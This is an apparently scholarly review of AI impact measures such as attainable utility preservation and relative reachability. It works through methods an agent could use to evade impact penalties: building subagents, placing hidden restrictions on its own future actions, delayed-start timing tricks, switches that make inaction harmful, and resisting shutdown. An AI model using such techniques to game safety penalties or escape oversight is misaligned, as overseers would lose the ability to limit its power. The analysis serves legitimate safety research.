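Suppose the baseline value is 5. The subagent's own plans produce 3, but it could produce 20. It promises to produce 5 on request. A's attainable utility is then the larger of 3 and 5, so the measured change is 0, even though A and the subagent together could obtain 20. The promise has to be for exactly 5, since a promise of 20 would count as a gain. As with the subagent that would take itself apart, A never makes the request.

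### How demanding these conditions are

Under the stepwise baseline, the subagent must keep A's attainable utilities steady only while A is building it. With a baseline fixed at the start, the subagent must keep matching the baseline values indefinitely, and those values change as the world changes. Suppose that in the baseline a passerby steps on the red button on turn 20. The baseline value rises as the person approaches and then falls to 0. If the subagent delays the passerby by one turn, A's attainable utility is below the baseline value before turn 20 and above it on turn 21.

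Armstrong probably had this kind of difficulty in mind in *Appendix*. He thinks his earlier construction, in which a subagent learns to teleport, also works with the initial inaction baseline. But he calls this baseline less "clean", especially in a dynamic world, and says a suitable subagent could be easier or harder to build.

Armstrong concedes that a large set of auxiliary rewards imposes many constraints, but he gives three reasons why a subagent might still help the agent evade the penalty. First, he found ways to satisfy the constraints in small worlds himself. Second, a powerful agent has many more actions to choose from, and its subagent is intelligent too. Third, the penalty doesn't have to be zero, because almost any useful plan incurs some penalty and the subagent only has to lower it.

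The third reply is the strongest because it doesn't require an exact match. The first reply shows only that the conditions can be met when there are one or two auxiliary rewards and whoever designed the subagent also designed the world.

How much the limit on acts restrains a subagent depends on the auxiliary rewards the designers choose. Random auxiliary rewards, unlike the variables in twenty billion questions, aren't meant to register every attempt by an AI to expand. Armstrong expects that a subagent could usually become very powerful without noticeably raising these rewards, and could then control them completely. It could hold each one at the level the penalty requires and do as it liked with everything else.

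### Results for the three measures

Armstrong's conclusions for the three main impact measures are as follows. "Neutralized" means that a subagent lets the agent escape the penalty.

| Measure | Can A build a subagent without a penalty? | Neutralized, stepwise inaction? | Neutralized, initial inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability (losses only) | Yes | Yes | No |
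| AUP (all changes) | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The stepwise column assumes a comparison without inaction rollouts.

Twenty billion questions allows A to build a subagent, but this doesn't help A under the initial inaction baseline, because the penalty doesn't depend on which machine makes the changes. A might want to put a subagent somewhere so remote that its effects wouldn't register, but A would have the same reason to go there itself.

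Relative reachability also allows A to build a subagent, provided that its list of states doesn't include details about A and its subagents. Whether AUP allows this is uncertain because a subagent usually adds to its maker's power, so A has to design the subagent carefully.

Krakovna had expected AUP to avoid the subagent problem under the initial inaction baseline, as relative reachability does. The proofs show that this holds for losses of power but not for gains. They also show that the two measures give different results because they use different functions f, not because they measure different quantities. Relative reachability with an absolute value would, like AUP, fail to limit the pair's gains, and AUP with a penalty only on losses would avoid the subagent problem.

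A reader of Armstrong's summary suggested that if relative reachability were safe from subagents, AUP could be made safe too by using rewards for being in particular states as its auxiliary rewards. Armstrong replied that the two measures formally have the same subagent problem in terms of excess power. In practice, he thinks a subagent undermines AUP's purpose much more, because AUP is meant to keep an agent's power low, while relative reachability is meant to keep it high. He also thinks this is the opposite of what designers would want, because subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker.

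Penalizing only losses is therefore a poor fix for AUP. It would pass Armstrong's test only because it no longer penalizes gains in power, and Turner and colleagues included those gains to discourage an agent from evading shutdown.

In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel restate the result, saying that creating subagents can get around a penalty on gaining ability but not one on losing it. They cite Armstrong for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. They also leave out the condition that the baseline is fixed at the start. Under the stepwise baseline, which they use in their own formula for AUP, an idle agent escapes a penalty on losses as well.

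Their review adds a reason to doubt the "No" for relative reachability. A subagent can weaken this penalty indirectly by letting the agent gain power, because a powerful enough agent can have large effects while keeping its options open. For example, an agent that could rebuild a city exactly as it was could demolish it and still reach the state in which the city stands. Naiff and Goel think the extra power would also weaken twenty billion questions, but not as much, because that penalty applies to the demolished city whether or not the agent could rebuild it.

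They also point out that an agent could exploit the gap between its own power and the pair's without building anything, by persuading a person to act for it. In the gridworld, A's attainable utility would stay at 0.430 if that person agreed to walk down the short corridor and press the blue button but would refuse to press the red one.

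## Limiting its own future actions to keep measured power constant

An agent can also keep its measured power low without a subagent or a human helper. In 2020 Armstrong told Turner that AUP fails if an agent can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, and that the subagent was an especially clear case of this more general weakness. Turner basically agreed.

The weakness comes from defining attainable utility, V(s), as the maximum expected auxiliary reward v(s; π) over all policies π open to the agent. If the agent gives up some of these policies, the maximum is taken over a smaller set, so V can fall but can't rise. The agent loses no task reward as long as it keeps π*, the policy it intends to follow. It can therefore acquire a new ability, which raises V, and then lower V again by giving up the policies that would use this ability to earn auxiliary reward. The only limit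 is that V(s) can't fall below v(s; π*), the expected auxiliary reward from following π*.

### A robot that stops itself from going south

Armstrong gives an example in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. A robot can move north, east, south or west, or do nothing. Its task reward is r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is p the first time it stands on a red button. The robot starts seven moves from red. The direct route to blue takes eight moves and passes a square three moves north of red. A detour takes 46 moves and takes the robot as far as 30 moves from red.

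Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for going from n moves away to m moves away is p|γⁿ − γᵐ|. While the robot only gets closer, the intermediate terms cancel, so the first half of the direct route adds p(γ³ − γ⁷) in total. The second half adds the same amount.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from going south for the next n turns without using up a turn. The fastest way to reach red is then to wait north of it until the block ends and take three steps south, which takes n + 3 turns in total. Blocking therefore incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). The walk to blue adds no further penalty, because the robot has to wait for the block to end whether it takes a step or stands still.

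The table uses γ = 0.9, p = 1 and r = 1.15. Like Armstrong's formulas, it discounts the task reward but not the penalties.

| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0.495 | 0.501 | −0.006 |
| Detour | 0.009 | 0.872 | −0.863 |
| Block south for 31 turns, then direct route | 0.495 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| Block south for 12 turns, then direct route | 0.495 | 0.272 | 0.223 |

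Without the block, the robot does best to stay where it is. With the block, it walks straight past the red button.

Armstrong has the block last more than 30 turns and writes that this plan beats both routes. That is true only if γ is no higher than about 0.9. Above that, losing access to red for so long incurs a larger penalty than walking past it. But a 12-turn block is enough, because the robot reaches blue after eight turns and is then four moves from the square north of red. For every γ between 0 and 1, the penalty for this shorter block is lower than the penalty for the direct route by pγ³(1 − γ⁴)²(2 + γ⁴).

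Inaction rollouts of a fixed length don't prevent this. If the comparison happens after l noops, the robot can make the block last l turns longer, so that it is still in force then.

### Paying to be bound

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its later choices. The robot in the table would give up as much as 0.223 in reward for the 12-turn block. Anyone who could offer it such a block could take reward from it in exchange, although the block doesn't help it reach either button.

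Researchers usually study time inconsistency that has other causes. Lattimore and Hutter, in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, examine agents whose preferences change because of how they discount future rewards. Armstrong's robot discounts every step by the same factor, which doesn't cause such changes by itself. Albers and Kraft study people who give too much weight to the present, and describe penalties and prohibitions that help them stick to their plans. A person who has a website blocked expects to be tempted by it, whereas the robot will never want to go south, even if it is able to. The robot restricts only what it *could* do if it had a different goal, and AUP measures this hypothetical behavior.

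Someone watching the robot's moves would therefore see nothing unusual, because it walks east along the same squares as a robot with no block and no penalty. They could notice the evasion only if they knew which moves the robot had made impossible for itself.

Turner saw a possible benefit in this. If reaching the goal would also make the agent better at an auxiliary task, the agent has a reason to gain its new power in a narrow, specialized form, which designers may want. For example, a robot that needs a stronger arm could fit one that only lifts the boxes it has to move. The restriction is a benefit if it would stay in place whoever controlled the robot, but a robot blocked for 12 turns is as capable as before once the block ends.

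### Which baselines the argument covers

Armstrong's argument covers the inaction, initial state and stepwise inaction baselines, although the post's title names the first two and its opening sentences introduce an argument about the third. The worked example uses the stepwise baseline, and a short passage at the end extends it to the other two. Turner also commented that other baselines can produce the same inconsistency for the same reason.

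The robot needs a different restriction for the fixed baselines, however. In both, the robot is still at its starting square, seven moves from red, so its penalty at a distance of n moves is p|γ⁷ − γⁿ|. With γ = 0.9 and p = 1, the penalties along the direct route total 0.94. The 12-turn block would raise the total to 1.10, because red would be more than seven turns away for most of the walk.

The robot needs to keep red exactly seven turns away. It could do this by adopting a permanent rule that it must wait four turns before any move south. From any square on the direct route, it could use those four turns to walk to the square north of red and then take three steps south. Its attainable utility would stay at γ⁷, and the total penalty would be 0. A subagent needs the same precision under the initial inaction baseline.

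### Where the inconsistency comes from

In a later post, Armstrong traces the inconsistency in the agent's preferences to the maximum in the definition of attainable utility, rather than to the stepwise baseline's moving at every step. He writes the penalty as a function of the environment, the agent's set of actions, the current state and the baseline state. If the set of actions made no difference, the penalty would be an ordinary reward that depended on the current state and perhaps the previous one. An agent that maximizes an ordinary reward has no reason to restrict its later choices, even if the baseline resets at every step.

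The "twenty billion questions" measure passes this test if the agent computes it from noops alone, because the variables it tracks, such as air pressure in Dhaka, don't depend on what the agent could have done. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) and relative reachability fail because both depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions.

Armstrong notes that whether the agent counts as time-inconsistent depends on how a designer describes the restriction. The designer can say that the robot loses the action "go south", or that it enters a state in which "go south" has the same effect as doing nothing. Under the second description, the set of actions never changes, so the agent is time-consistent by definition, but it would still put itself into that state for the same reason.

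The two descriptions suggest different defenses. A commenter on the post pointed out that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. If an outside evaluator always assumes that the agent has its full set of actions, a private vow not to go south doesn't change the penalty. The agent would have to convince the evaluator that it was bound by the vow. But if the evaluator believed such promises, the commenter added, the agent could make a much broader one, such as to follow only the policy with the smallest penalty that still achieves its goal. The evaluator would then leave all the high-penalty actions out of its calculation.

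Ignoring promises would therefore stop the easiest form of self-restriction, but it would not stop an agent from breaking its own legs or welding a door shut, because an evaluator with an accurate model of the world has to account for physical changes. Physical restrictions are likely to take time, use up materials and interfere with the task, so Armstrong's assumption that an agent can block its own actions without such drawbacks matters a good deal.

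### A machine that limits survival

Turner described a similar trick in a 2020 post. The auxiliary reward in his example is 1 for every step the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. He considered this a good stand-in for power in general, because an agent that gathers resources, resists being switched off or takes over the world also improves its chances of survival.

Suppose people will switch the agent off after 100 steps unless it takes control of the building now. With γ = 0.99, the agent's attainable utility for survival is 63.4 if it idles and 100 if it takes control. Dividing the difference by 63.4 gives a penalty of 0.58λ for taking control.

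In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that monitors its behavior. If the agent appears to be pursuing survival for its own sake, the machine limits it to its original prospects, in this case by switching it off after 100 steps. The maximum auxiliary reward the agent could get is therefore still 63.4, so the penalty is 0. Meanwhile, the agent can use the building for its task.

The lower limit on V makes this harder. If the agent's real plan keeps it running beyond step 100, it could collect the extra survival reward by following that plan. The machine would not intervene, and the measured value would rise above 63.4. To avoid the penalty completely, the agent has to let the shutdown happen in reality as well. The machine therefore hides only an ability to survive that the agent doesn't use, though the agent can still do a great deal of damage in 100 steps or leave equipment running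 afterward.

### Turner's redesigned penalty

Turner's answer was to penalize increases in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. He relied on a conjecture that goals in conflict with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. Since an agent seeks power to achieve its own goal, he argued, this penalty could remove that incentive without designers having to find auxiliary rewards that capture every form of power.

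He made four changes to the formula. From here on, Q and V without a subscript refer to the task reward R.

The first change replaces the auxiliary reward with R itself:

Penalty = λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

This removes the gap that the survival machine exploits. The agent can't become much better at R while its measured ability at R stays the same, because giving up enough options to hide the improvement would also mean giving up the plan that made it worthwhile. Turner also answered the objection that the agent maximizes R minus the penalty rather than R itself. The penalty is never negative, so the agent can't expect more from the combined reward than from R alone, and keeping V low keeps both low.

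The second change is to ignore immediate reward. A Q-value includes the reward for the current step, so the first formula would penalize the agent for any task reward it earned. Let Eₐ[V] be the expected value of V in the next state if the agent takes action a, and E∅[V] the expected value if it does nothing. The numerator becomes |Eₐ[V] − E∅[V]|. The agent can now collect a reward without a penalty as long as its expected value afterward is no better than if it had done nothing. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab as much reward as it can in a single step.

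Third, Turner changed the denominator from the value of idling to V(s) − Q(s, ∅), the amount the agent would lose by idling for one step. He thought an agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being useful and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. Dividing by the value of idling gives a penalty of 0.8λ for the first increase and only 0.1λ for the second. If the new denominator is zero, idling is already optimal and the agent idles.

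The new denominator also helps with the delayed shutdown that a one-step comparison misses. The measured difference is still tiny, but dividing it by the equally tiny loss from waiting makes the penalty large again.

The last change is to penalize only increases. A cautious agent often passes up chances to do better at its task, and Turner didn't want to penalize it for that. Nor did he want to penalize it for using up a reward that it can collect only once. The final reward is

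R(s, a) − λ · max(Eₐ[V] − E∅[V], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

### What the new scaling does

Turner notes that the penalty for a step is generally no more than λ. When neither the best action nor the noop earns an immediate reward, V(s) = γEₐ[V] for the best action and Q(s, ∅) = γE∅[V], so the fraction is exactly 1/γ. The penalty for the best action is then λ/γ, however much is at stake.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a paperclip-making agent can idle, sharpen a tool or seize a neighboring factory. It can seize the factory only on the first day. None of these actions earns an immediate reward.

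| Day and action | V in the next state | Increase over idling | V(s) − Q(s, ∅) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, sharpen the tool | 10.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.011λ |
| First day, seize the factory | 20 | 10 | 9 | 1.11λ |
| Second day, sharpen the tool | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.11λ |

V after idling is 10 on both days. On the first day, the formula does what Turner wants, because seizing the factory incurs 100 times the penalty for sharpening the tool. On the second day, sharpening the tool incurs as large a penalty as seizing the factory did, only because the agent has no better option.

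This affects Turner's proposed method for choosing λ, in which designers start with a high value and lower it slowly until the agent does something useful. If catastrophic plans always incurred, say, ten times the penalty of any plan the designers wanted, the agent would become useful long before it became dangerous. That condition holds on the first day but not across the two days. The agent will sharpen the tool on the second day only if λ is below 0.081, because the improvement is worth just 0.09 after discounting. At that λ, the penalty for seizing the factory is less than 0.09, while the gain is 9.

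### The off-switch check

Turner tested the redesign on Correction, his off-switch level, which has only about 19 states. With the original one-step formula, the agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1. With the final formula, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or lower. The final formula also didn't need the longer rollouts that AUP had previously required to pass this level.

The two thresholds have different causes. Under the original formula, the main penalty comes at the end, because reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary attainable utility to zero. The agent earns 1 for the goal and loses about λ. Under the final formula, the agent incurs no penalty for reaching the goal, but it does incur one for following the best route there.

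The calculation above suggests that the switch had little to do with the lower threshold. Each step before the goal on the best route incurs a penalty of λ/γ, whether the agent disables a switch or crosses an empty square. With γ close to 1, a goal worth 1 is no longer worth reaching if it takes more than about 1/λ steps. A threshold of 0.125 corresponds to roughly eight steps. An agent with the same λ should also refuse to walk to a harmless goal at the same distance.

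The test shows that the redesigned penalty can outweigh the reward for resisting shutdown in one tiny world, but not that the agent can tell resistance from ordinary work. Turner called it a sanity check and left open whether the formula would produce useful, moderate behavior in richer environments. Krakovna suggested testing this in an environment where an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A successful penalty would have to make the agent deliver the strawberry without taking over at some value of λ, instead of switching straight from taking over to doing nothing.

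### Objections to penalizing progress on the task

Krakovna rejected using the task reward as the auxiliary reward. She argued that the penalty would then directly oppose the task, so the agent would probably either do nothing or just maximize the task reward, depending on λ. The constant penalty of λ/γ along a direct route supports her concern.

She also objected that the redesign gives up AUP's original purpose of preventing side effects. In her example, an AI system in a biology laboratory earns reward by designing new viruses, one of which escapes and causes a pandemic. The redesign doesn't penalize the system for a pandemic that doesn't help it design more viruses, but does penalize it for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task.

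The same problem would appear in SafeLife, a set of procedurally generated game levels in which an agent builds some patterns and should leave others alone. AUP did well there with a single random auxiliary reward. Krakovna expected the redesign to do badly, since destroying a pattern doesn't improve the agent's ability to build new ones. Turner agreed, but he wanted to deal with power-seeking first because he expected a sufficiently intelligent system to avoid breaking things while people still had power over it. Krakovna doubted that power-seeking would be the main route to disaster, because a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war doesn't require anyone to take over the world.

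Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the underlying idea was clear enough to formalize. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make employees work longer hours or switch to better steel. He also asked what it would mean to work toward a cure for cancer without becoming better able to cure it. These questions are difficult because the early steps of almost any plan make the later ones possible. For example, an agent that has to reach for the wire before bending it into a paperclip incurs a penalty for reaching.

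Shah added that an agent that predicts everything correctly never gains power unexpectedly, because its current V already includes every future opportunity. Any measured gain depends on comparing the agent's plan with something less effective, such as a period of inaction. Turner said this argument made him more pessimistic about finding a clean definition of gaining power.

The redesign also left the agent with an incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible, which Turner listed among the main remaining problems. He thought the agent might still build a subagent to smooth out small fluctuations in its attainable utility. Armstrong also described how the agent could get around the formula itself by arranging what would happen if it paused, a method that a reader named Ofer had pointed out first.

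In the discussion, Turner said he didn't consider the formula safe for a highly capable system and wouldn't want anyone to build it into one. About a year later, he had come to think that penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable utility was worse than penalizing average gains across many rewards. His 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents AUP with a range of auxiliary tasks, and he states there that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

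### Reward functions and learned goals

Turner later also rejected an assumption behind the redesign, that a reward function specifies what an agent wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward shapes a trained system by reinforcing some of its internal computations, and that the system needn't end up pursuing reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. In a 2023 note, he limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behavior directly according to the rewards it receives.

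The formulas in this section don't directly predict the behavior of systems trained in this way. A network trained with an AUP penalty might never try to restrict its future actions, because it might not be trying to minimize the penalty. For the same reason, subtracting a penalty for power during training doesn't guarantee that the system will avoid power. Armstrong's argument applies most directly to an agent that calculates its attainable utilities and chooses the action with the best total, as the robot in the corridor does.

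## Changing what inaction would lead to

Turner's redesigned penalty compares how well an agent can expect to do at its own task after an action with how well it can expect to do after a noop. He regarded the choice of noop as the formula's last arbitrary decision. But the agent's earlier actions affect both sides of the comparison. If the agent can arrange for a noop to lead to the same result as the action it wants to take, the measured difference is small however much the action achieves.

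### A subagent that waits for one turn

In Ofer and Armstrong's construction, an agent, A, needs N turns to build a subagent that will pursue the task reward. A starts with the subagent's program. If A finishes on turn N, the subagent holds A back for one turn and then begins the task. If A finishes on turn N + 1, the subagent begins immediately.

Suppose N is 5, γ is 0.9 and the subagent's work is worth 10 from the moment it begins. If A builds without a break, it finishes after five turns and loses the sixth to the restraint, so it can expect 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31. If A pauses once, it finishes after six turns and loses no more time, so it can expect the same. The penalty for building instead of pausing is therefore zero.

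The table gives A's V-value for the task at the end of each turn, both for this subagent and for an ordinary one that begins work as soon as it is complete.

| Turn | Waiting subagent, A builds | Waiting subagent, A pauses | Ordinary subagent, A builds | Ordinary subagent, A pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 5.90 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 7.29 |
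| 4 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 |

One turn of waiting is enough for the whole job because each comparison involves only one hypothetical pause, and A never takes any of these pauses. From turn 6 onward A does nothing, which incurs no penalty anyway.

Waiting lowers the plan's value from 5.90 to 5.31. Under Turner's formula, each step of building an ordinary subagent would incur a penalty of λ/γ, for a discounted total of 4.55λ over five turns. A therefore does better with the waiting subagent if λ is above about 0.13.

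### Why the redesign doesn't prevent it

Turner had argued that an agent could hide a gain from the redesigned penalty only by giving the gain up. In the timing construction, A gives up only one turn's discount on the plan's value, however powerful the subagent is. Building the subagent and pausing differ in value only by the turn that a pause would waste, so A can make them equal by wasting one turn itself.

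A has to idle whenever the formula's denominator, V(s) − Q(s, ∅), is zero. On the first turn the denominator is positive, because A could still start an ordinary subagent. From the second turn on, building and pausing have exactly the same value. If A has no better option, the rule makes it pause, which uses up its spare turn.

But Armstrong assumes only that building the subagent is *close* to optimal. If A also has a plan worth 0.1 more than building it, the denominator is 0.1, and the penalty for building is 0/0.1 = 0. The better plan incurs the usual penalty of λ/γ, so A prefers to build the subagent whenever λ is above 0.09.

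Inaction rollouts would reduce the value of the plan. Turner's final formula compares outcomes only one step ahead. If the comparison came after n further noops, the subagent would have to wait until turn N + n + 1 to begin, however early A finished it. With n = 9, it would begin on turn 15, and the plan would be worth 10 × 0.9¹⁵ = 2.06. This would deter an impatient agent, but a patient one would still go ahead, because at γ = 0.996, waiting from turn 5 to turn 15 lowers the value by only 4%.

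Turner replied that his redesign seemed to have closed many loopholes, so the next one to exploit was exactly how inaction is measured. He expected further improvements to fix this. People had repeatedly told him that some problem doomed AUP, and each time the problem had turned out to be a fixable design choice. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2). He accepted that this problem had survived all his other changes and that this suggested it was harder, but he thought the evidence was weak.

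Laplace's rule is unreliable here because it assumes that the next problem will resemble the earlier ones. Turner replaced the auxiliary reward, the scaling and the treatment of decreases, but each version still subtracted a noop branch, and the timing construction exploits that subtraction.

### A device that acts when the agent stops

The timing construction makes a pause lead to an outcome as good as the agent's plan, but an agent could also make a pause lead to one as bad. Suppose an agent operates a dam above a town, and the penalty uses a single variable that is 10 while the town is dry and 1 once it has flooded. Opening the gates would help the agent with its task but flood the town, so the penalty under the stepwise baseline is |1 − 10| = 9.

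The agent now installs a switch that opens the gates whenever it does a noop.

| Next action | Penalty without the switch | Penalty with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gates | 9 | 0 |
| Keep the gates shut and inspect the wall | 0 | 9 |

With the switch in place, inaction floods the town, so flooding it is no longer a deviation from the baseline. Inspecting the wall keeps the town dry and now incurs the penalty that flooding it used to. If the penalty applied only to decreases, neither action would be penalized.

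The switch resembles the subagent in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that responds to whether its maker follows a default policy. But the switch makes the imagined branch a disaster, whereas that subagent makes it look harmless.

Installing the switch incurs no penalty in a one-step comparison, because the town is still dry on the next turn. With inaction rollouts, the gates open at the first noop after installation. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum gives a rollout value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, compared with 10 without the switch, so the agent incurs a penalty of 8.1 for installing it, nearly as much as the 9 the switch was meant to avoid.

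A slower switch doesn't help the agent. If the gates open only after 20 idle turns, the penalty for installing the switch falls to 1.1, but the penalty for opening the gates directly rises to 7.8, because the town would stay dry for much of the baseline rollout.

Rollouts therefore remove most of the benefit when the agent has to create the danger itself, but none of it when the danger already exists. As the red-light example showed, the driver of a moving car is in the same position as the dam's operator with the switch installed.

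An agent can also use a person in place of the switch. Once the agent has persuaded someone to act, that person goes on acting while the agent idles, and the stepwise baseline includes the results. According to a comment under *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, the stepwise baseline avoids offsetting but leaves an incentive to manipulate people, while the initial inaction baseline removes that incentive but can lead to offsetting. The commenter wondered whether some combination could avoid both problems.

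### Other definitions of inaction

Turner didn't think designers had to choose the noop carefully. He expected a randomly selected action to work as well, unless it systematically helped the agent get better at its task.

Using a random action as the baseline offers some protection at the dam. Suppose the agent has ten actions, including the noop and opening the gates. With the switch installed, only these two flood the town, so the baseline averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and the penalty for opening the gates is 7.2 instead of 0. But the agent could install a switch that floods the town if the agent departs from its plan in any way. Every action would then flood the town, and the penalty would be 0 again.

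A random action does not stop the timing construction either, because most actions other than building delay the subagent by one turn, just as a pause does. Only an action that damaged the work would make building look like a gain.

Random baselines also penalize inaction. Without any switch, one action in ten floods the town, so the baseline averages 9.1 and an agent that does nothing gets a penalty of 0.9. Designers could avoid this by drawing one harmless action at the start and using it throughout, but the agent could then treat that action as its noop.

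A weaker default policy is better for tasks that the agent can't safely interrupt. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts design a policy known to be safe, such as one that keeps a car in its lane. They warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider the problem open and say designers have to solve it before they can use impact penalties for continuous control.

The better the default policy is at the agent's task, the more of the agent's own gains the penalty misses. On the first turn of building an ordinary subagent, the difference between building and pausing is 0.66. If the default policy would take the building step half the time, the difference falls to 0.33. A designer therefore wants a policy that is good at keeping the car on the road but bad at everything that could give the agent power. The two abilities may be hard to separate, because a policy that can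 handle traffic has to respond to whatever the agent has put in its way.

The default could also be what people expected the agent to do. In an online discussion of baselines, one participant suggested this as an account of what people mean by impact, using other drivers as an example. Under the stepwise baseline, each driver has a huge effect on you just by staying conscious, because the alternative is that they pass out at the wheel. If the comparison begins before they leave home, the alternative is an empty road, so their effect is to keep you from driving at 120 miles per hour. Comparing their driving with what you expected gives the ordinary answer, that normal driving has almost no impact.

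The participant wasn't proposing this as a penalty and saw no clear way to program it. Another objected that it requires a lot of information from people, whose expectations may be contradictory. An agent could also change those expectations. If it opened the gates a little further each week, people might come to expect a flood, and the penalty for causing one would shrink.

Naiff and Goel discuss letting the agent choose a policy for a window of τ steps and comparing the result with τ steps of inaction. The agent can then affect the baseline only between windows. Suppose a window lasts 20 turns, and the penalty compares the agent's prospects at the end. An agent that had stayed idle could still build an ordinary subagent in five turns, so its V-value would be 5.90. If A finished a subagent on turn 5, the subagent would have to wait until turn 25 to match that V-value, which would reduce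 the plan's value to 10 × 0.9²⁵ = 0.72.

Within each window, the agent has a reason to offset its effects, and it can still cause harm that arrives after the window ends. Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting is acceptable or even useful, as when a robot closes a door it has opened. They worry more about an agent that tries to undo something it did long ago, after people have made decisions that relied on the result.

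The next table compares the definitions in the dam and moving car examples. The figures are the penalties for opening the gates after installing a switch, calculated without rollouts.

| Comparison branch | Switch responds to noops | Switch responds to any change of plan | In a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop at each step | 0 | 0 | The car crashes |
| Random action | 7.2 | 0 | The car may swerve |
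| Weaker policy that only does maintenance | 9 | 0 | Safe if the policy can drive |
| Noops since the start | 9 | 9 | The car crashes if the agent took over on the road |
| Agent never switched on | 9 | 9 | A person keeps driving |

In the first three rows, the comparison starts from a state the agent has already changed. Replacing the noop with a different action makes the agent redesign its switch but does not remove it.

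### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

The last row is Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline. They write X for the event that the start signal gets through the unstable gas and turns the AI on, and ¬X for the event that the gas blocks it. The penalty compares the world the AI expects given X with the world it expects given ¬X. In the second world, the AI never turns on, so it can't have installed a switch or programmed a subagent.

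Lindner and colleagues say that a baseline in which nobody switched the agent on differs slightly from one in which the agent has done nothing since the start, because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. The difference is large in one of their own examples. If an agent takes over a moving car from a person and then does nothing, the car probably crashes. If nobody had switched the agent on, the person would presumably have kept driving.

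A blocked signal is also a real possibility, unlike a noop that a programmer inserts into a simulation. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* describes counterfactuals that are at least well defined, in which one replaces a chunk of atoms with another and lets the laws of physics run on. The replacement breaks those laws, which would never happen in reality. A subagent that could detect the break would know that it was in the comparison and could behave accordingly, whereas a blocked signal would not reveal this.

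This baseline doesn't work with every deviation measure. AUP and relative reachability depend on what the agent could achieve in the baseline state, and an agent that is switched off can achieve nothing. Measures that describe the world directly, such as twenty billion questions, don't have this problem. *Reduced impact AI* proposes another such measure, which counts an AI's impact as low if its existence is undetectable in a later slice of the future. Because the AI might hide its traces from people, or leave nobody alive to look for them, the test has to be whether a hypothetical smarter AI could detect them. Wiring up a switch at the dam would leave traces too.

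Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that if the AI failed to start, people would probably question their estimate of the odds and try again. The world given ¬X would then contain the same AI a little later.

A critic of the proposal described how it could fail. Suppose people would switch on a similar AI three months after a failed start. Either AI could build a device set to go off four months after the first start date. The device goes off whether or not the first start succeeds, so by this measure neither AI has changed anything. The first AI has no causal influence on the comparison branch, but it can predict that an AI with the same design will reason as it does. Waiting longer before the second attempt doesn't help, because the AIs can set the device for a later date.

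People could instead respond to a failed start with a different safety method. The critic argued that if that method works, people didn't need the low-impact AI. If it fails and destroys the world, the low-impact AI has a reason to destroy the world too, to match that outcome.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI ignore future attempts to turn it on, but they leave the details to other work. The critic's argument depends on the AI expecting such attempts, so a reliable way to make the AI ignore them would answer most of that argument. The AI would then compare the real world with one it knew to be unrealistic, in which people build an AI, see it fail to start and give up.

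The comparison has another problem even if nobody tries again. News that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that no penalty weight would then be safe, because the AI could only do nothing or have a large impact. They propose keeping it in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running. The box is meant to make the two worlds more alike, while the penalty is meant to restrain the AI.

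### Designing the comparison branch

Designers can also change what inaction leads to, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest doing so to get useful work out of a low-impact AI. A coherent message from the AI's box is strong evidence that the AI is running, so they suggest adding something else to the box that could also write one, such as a chatbot or a person, and that takes over if the signal to turn on the AI fails. A message is then normal whether or not the AI is running.

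With only this change, the AI has a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more. To get better advice from it, the designers compare only worlds in which the advice turned out well. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, the designers announce whether the stock outperformed all the others. Given ¬X, the chance that they announce success is 1/1000. The penalty compares the world in which the AI chose the best stock with the world in which a random choice happened to be the best one. Choosing well adds nothing to the penalty, but taking over the stock exchange would add to it, because a lucky guess wouldn't lead to a takeover.

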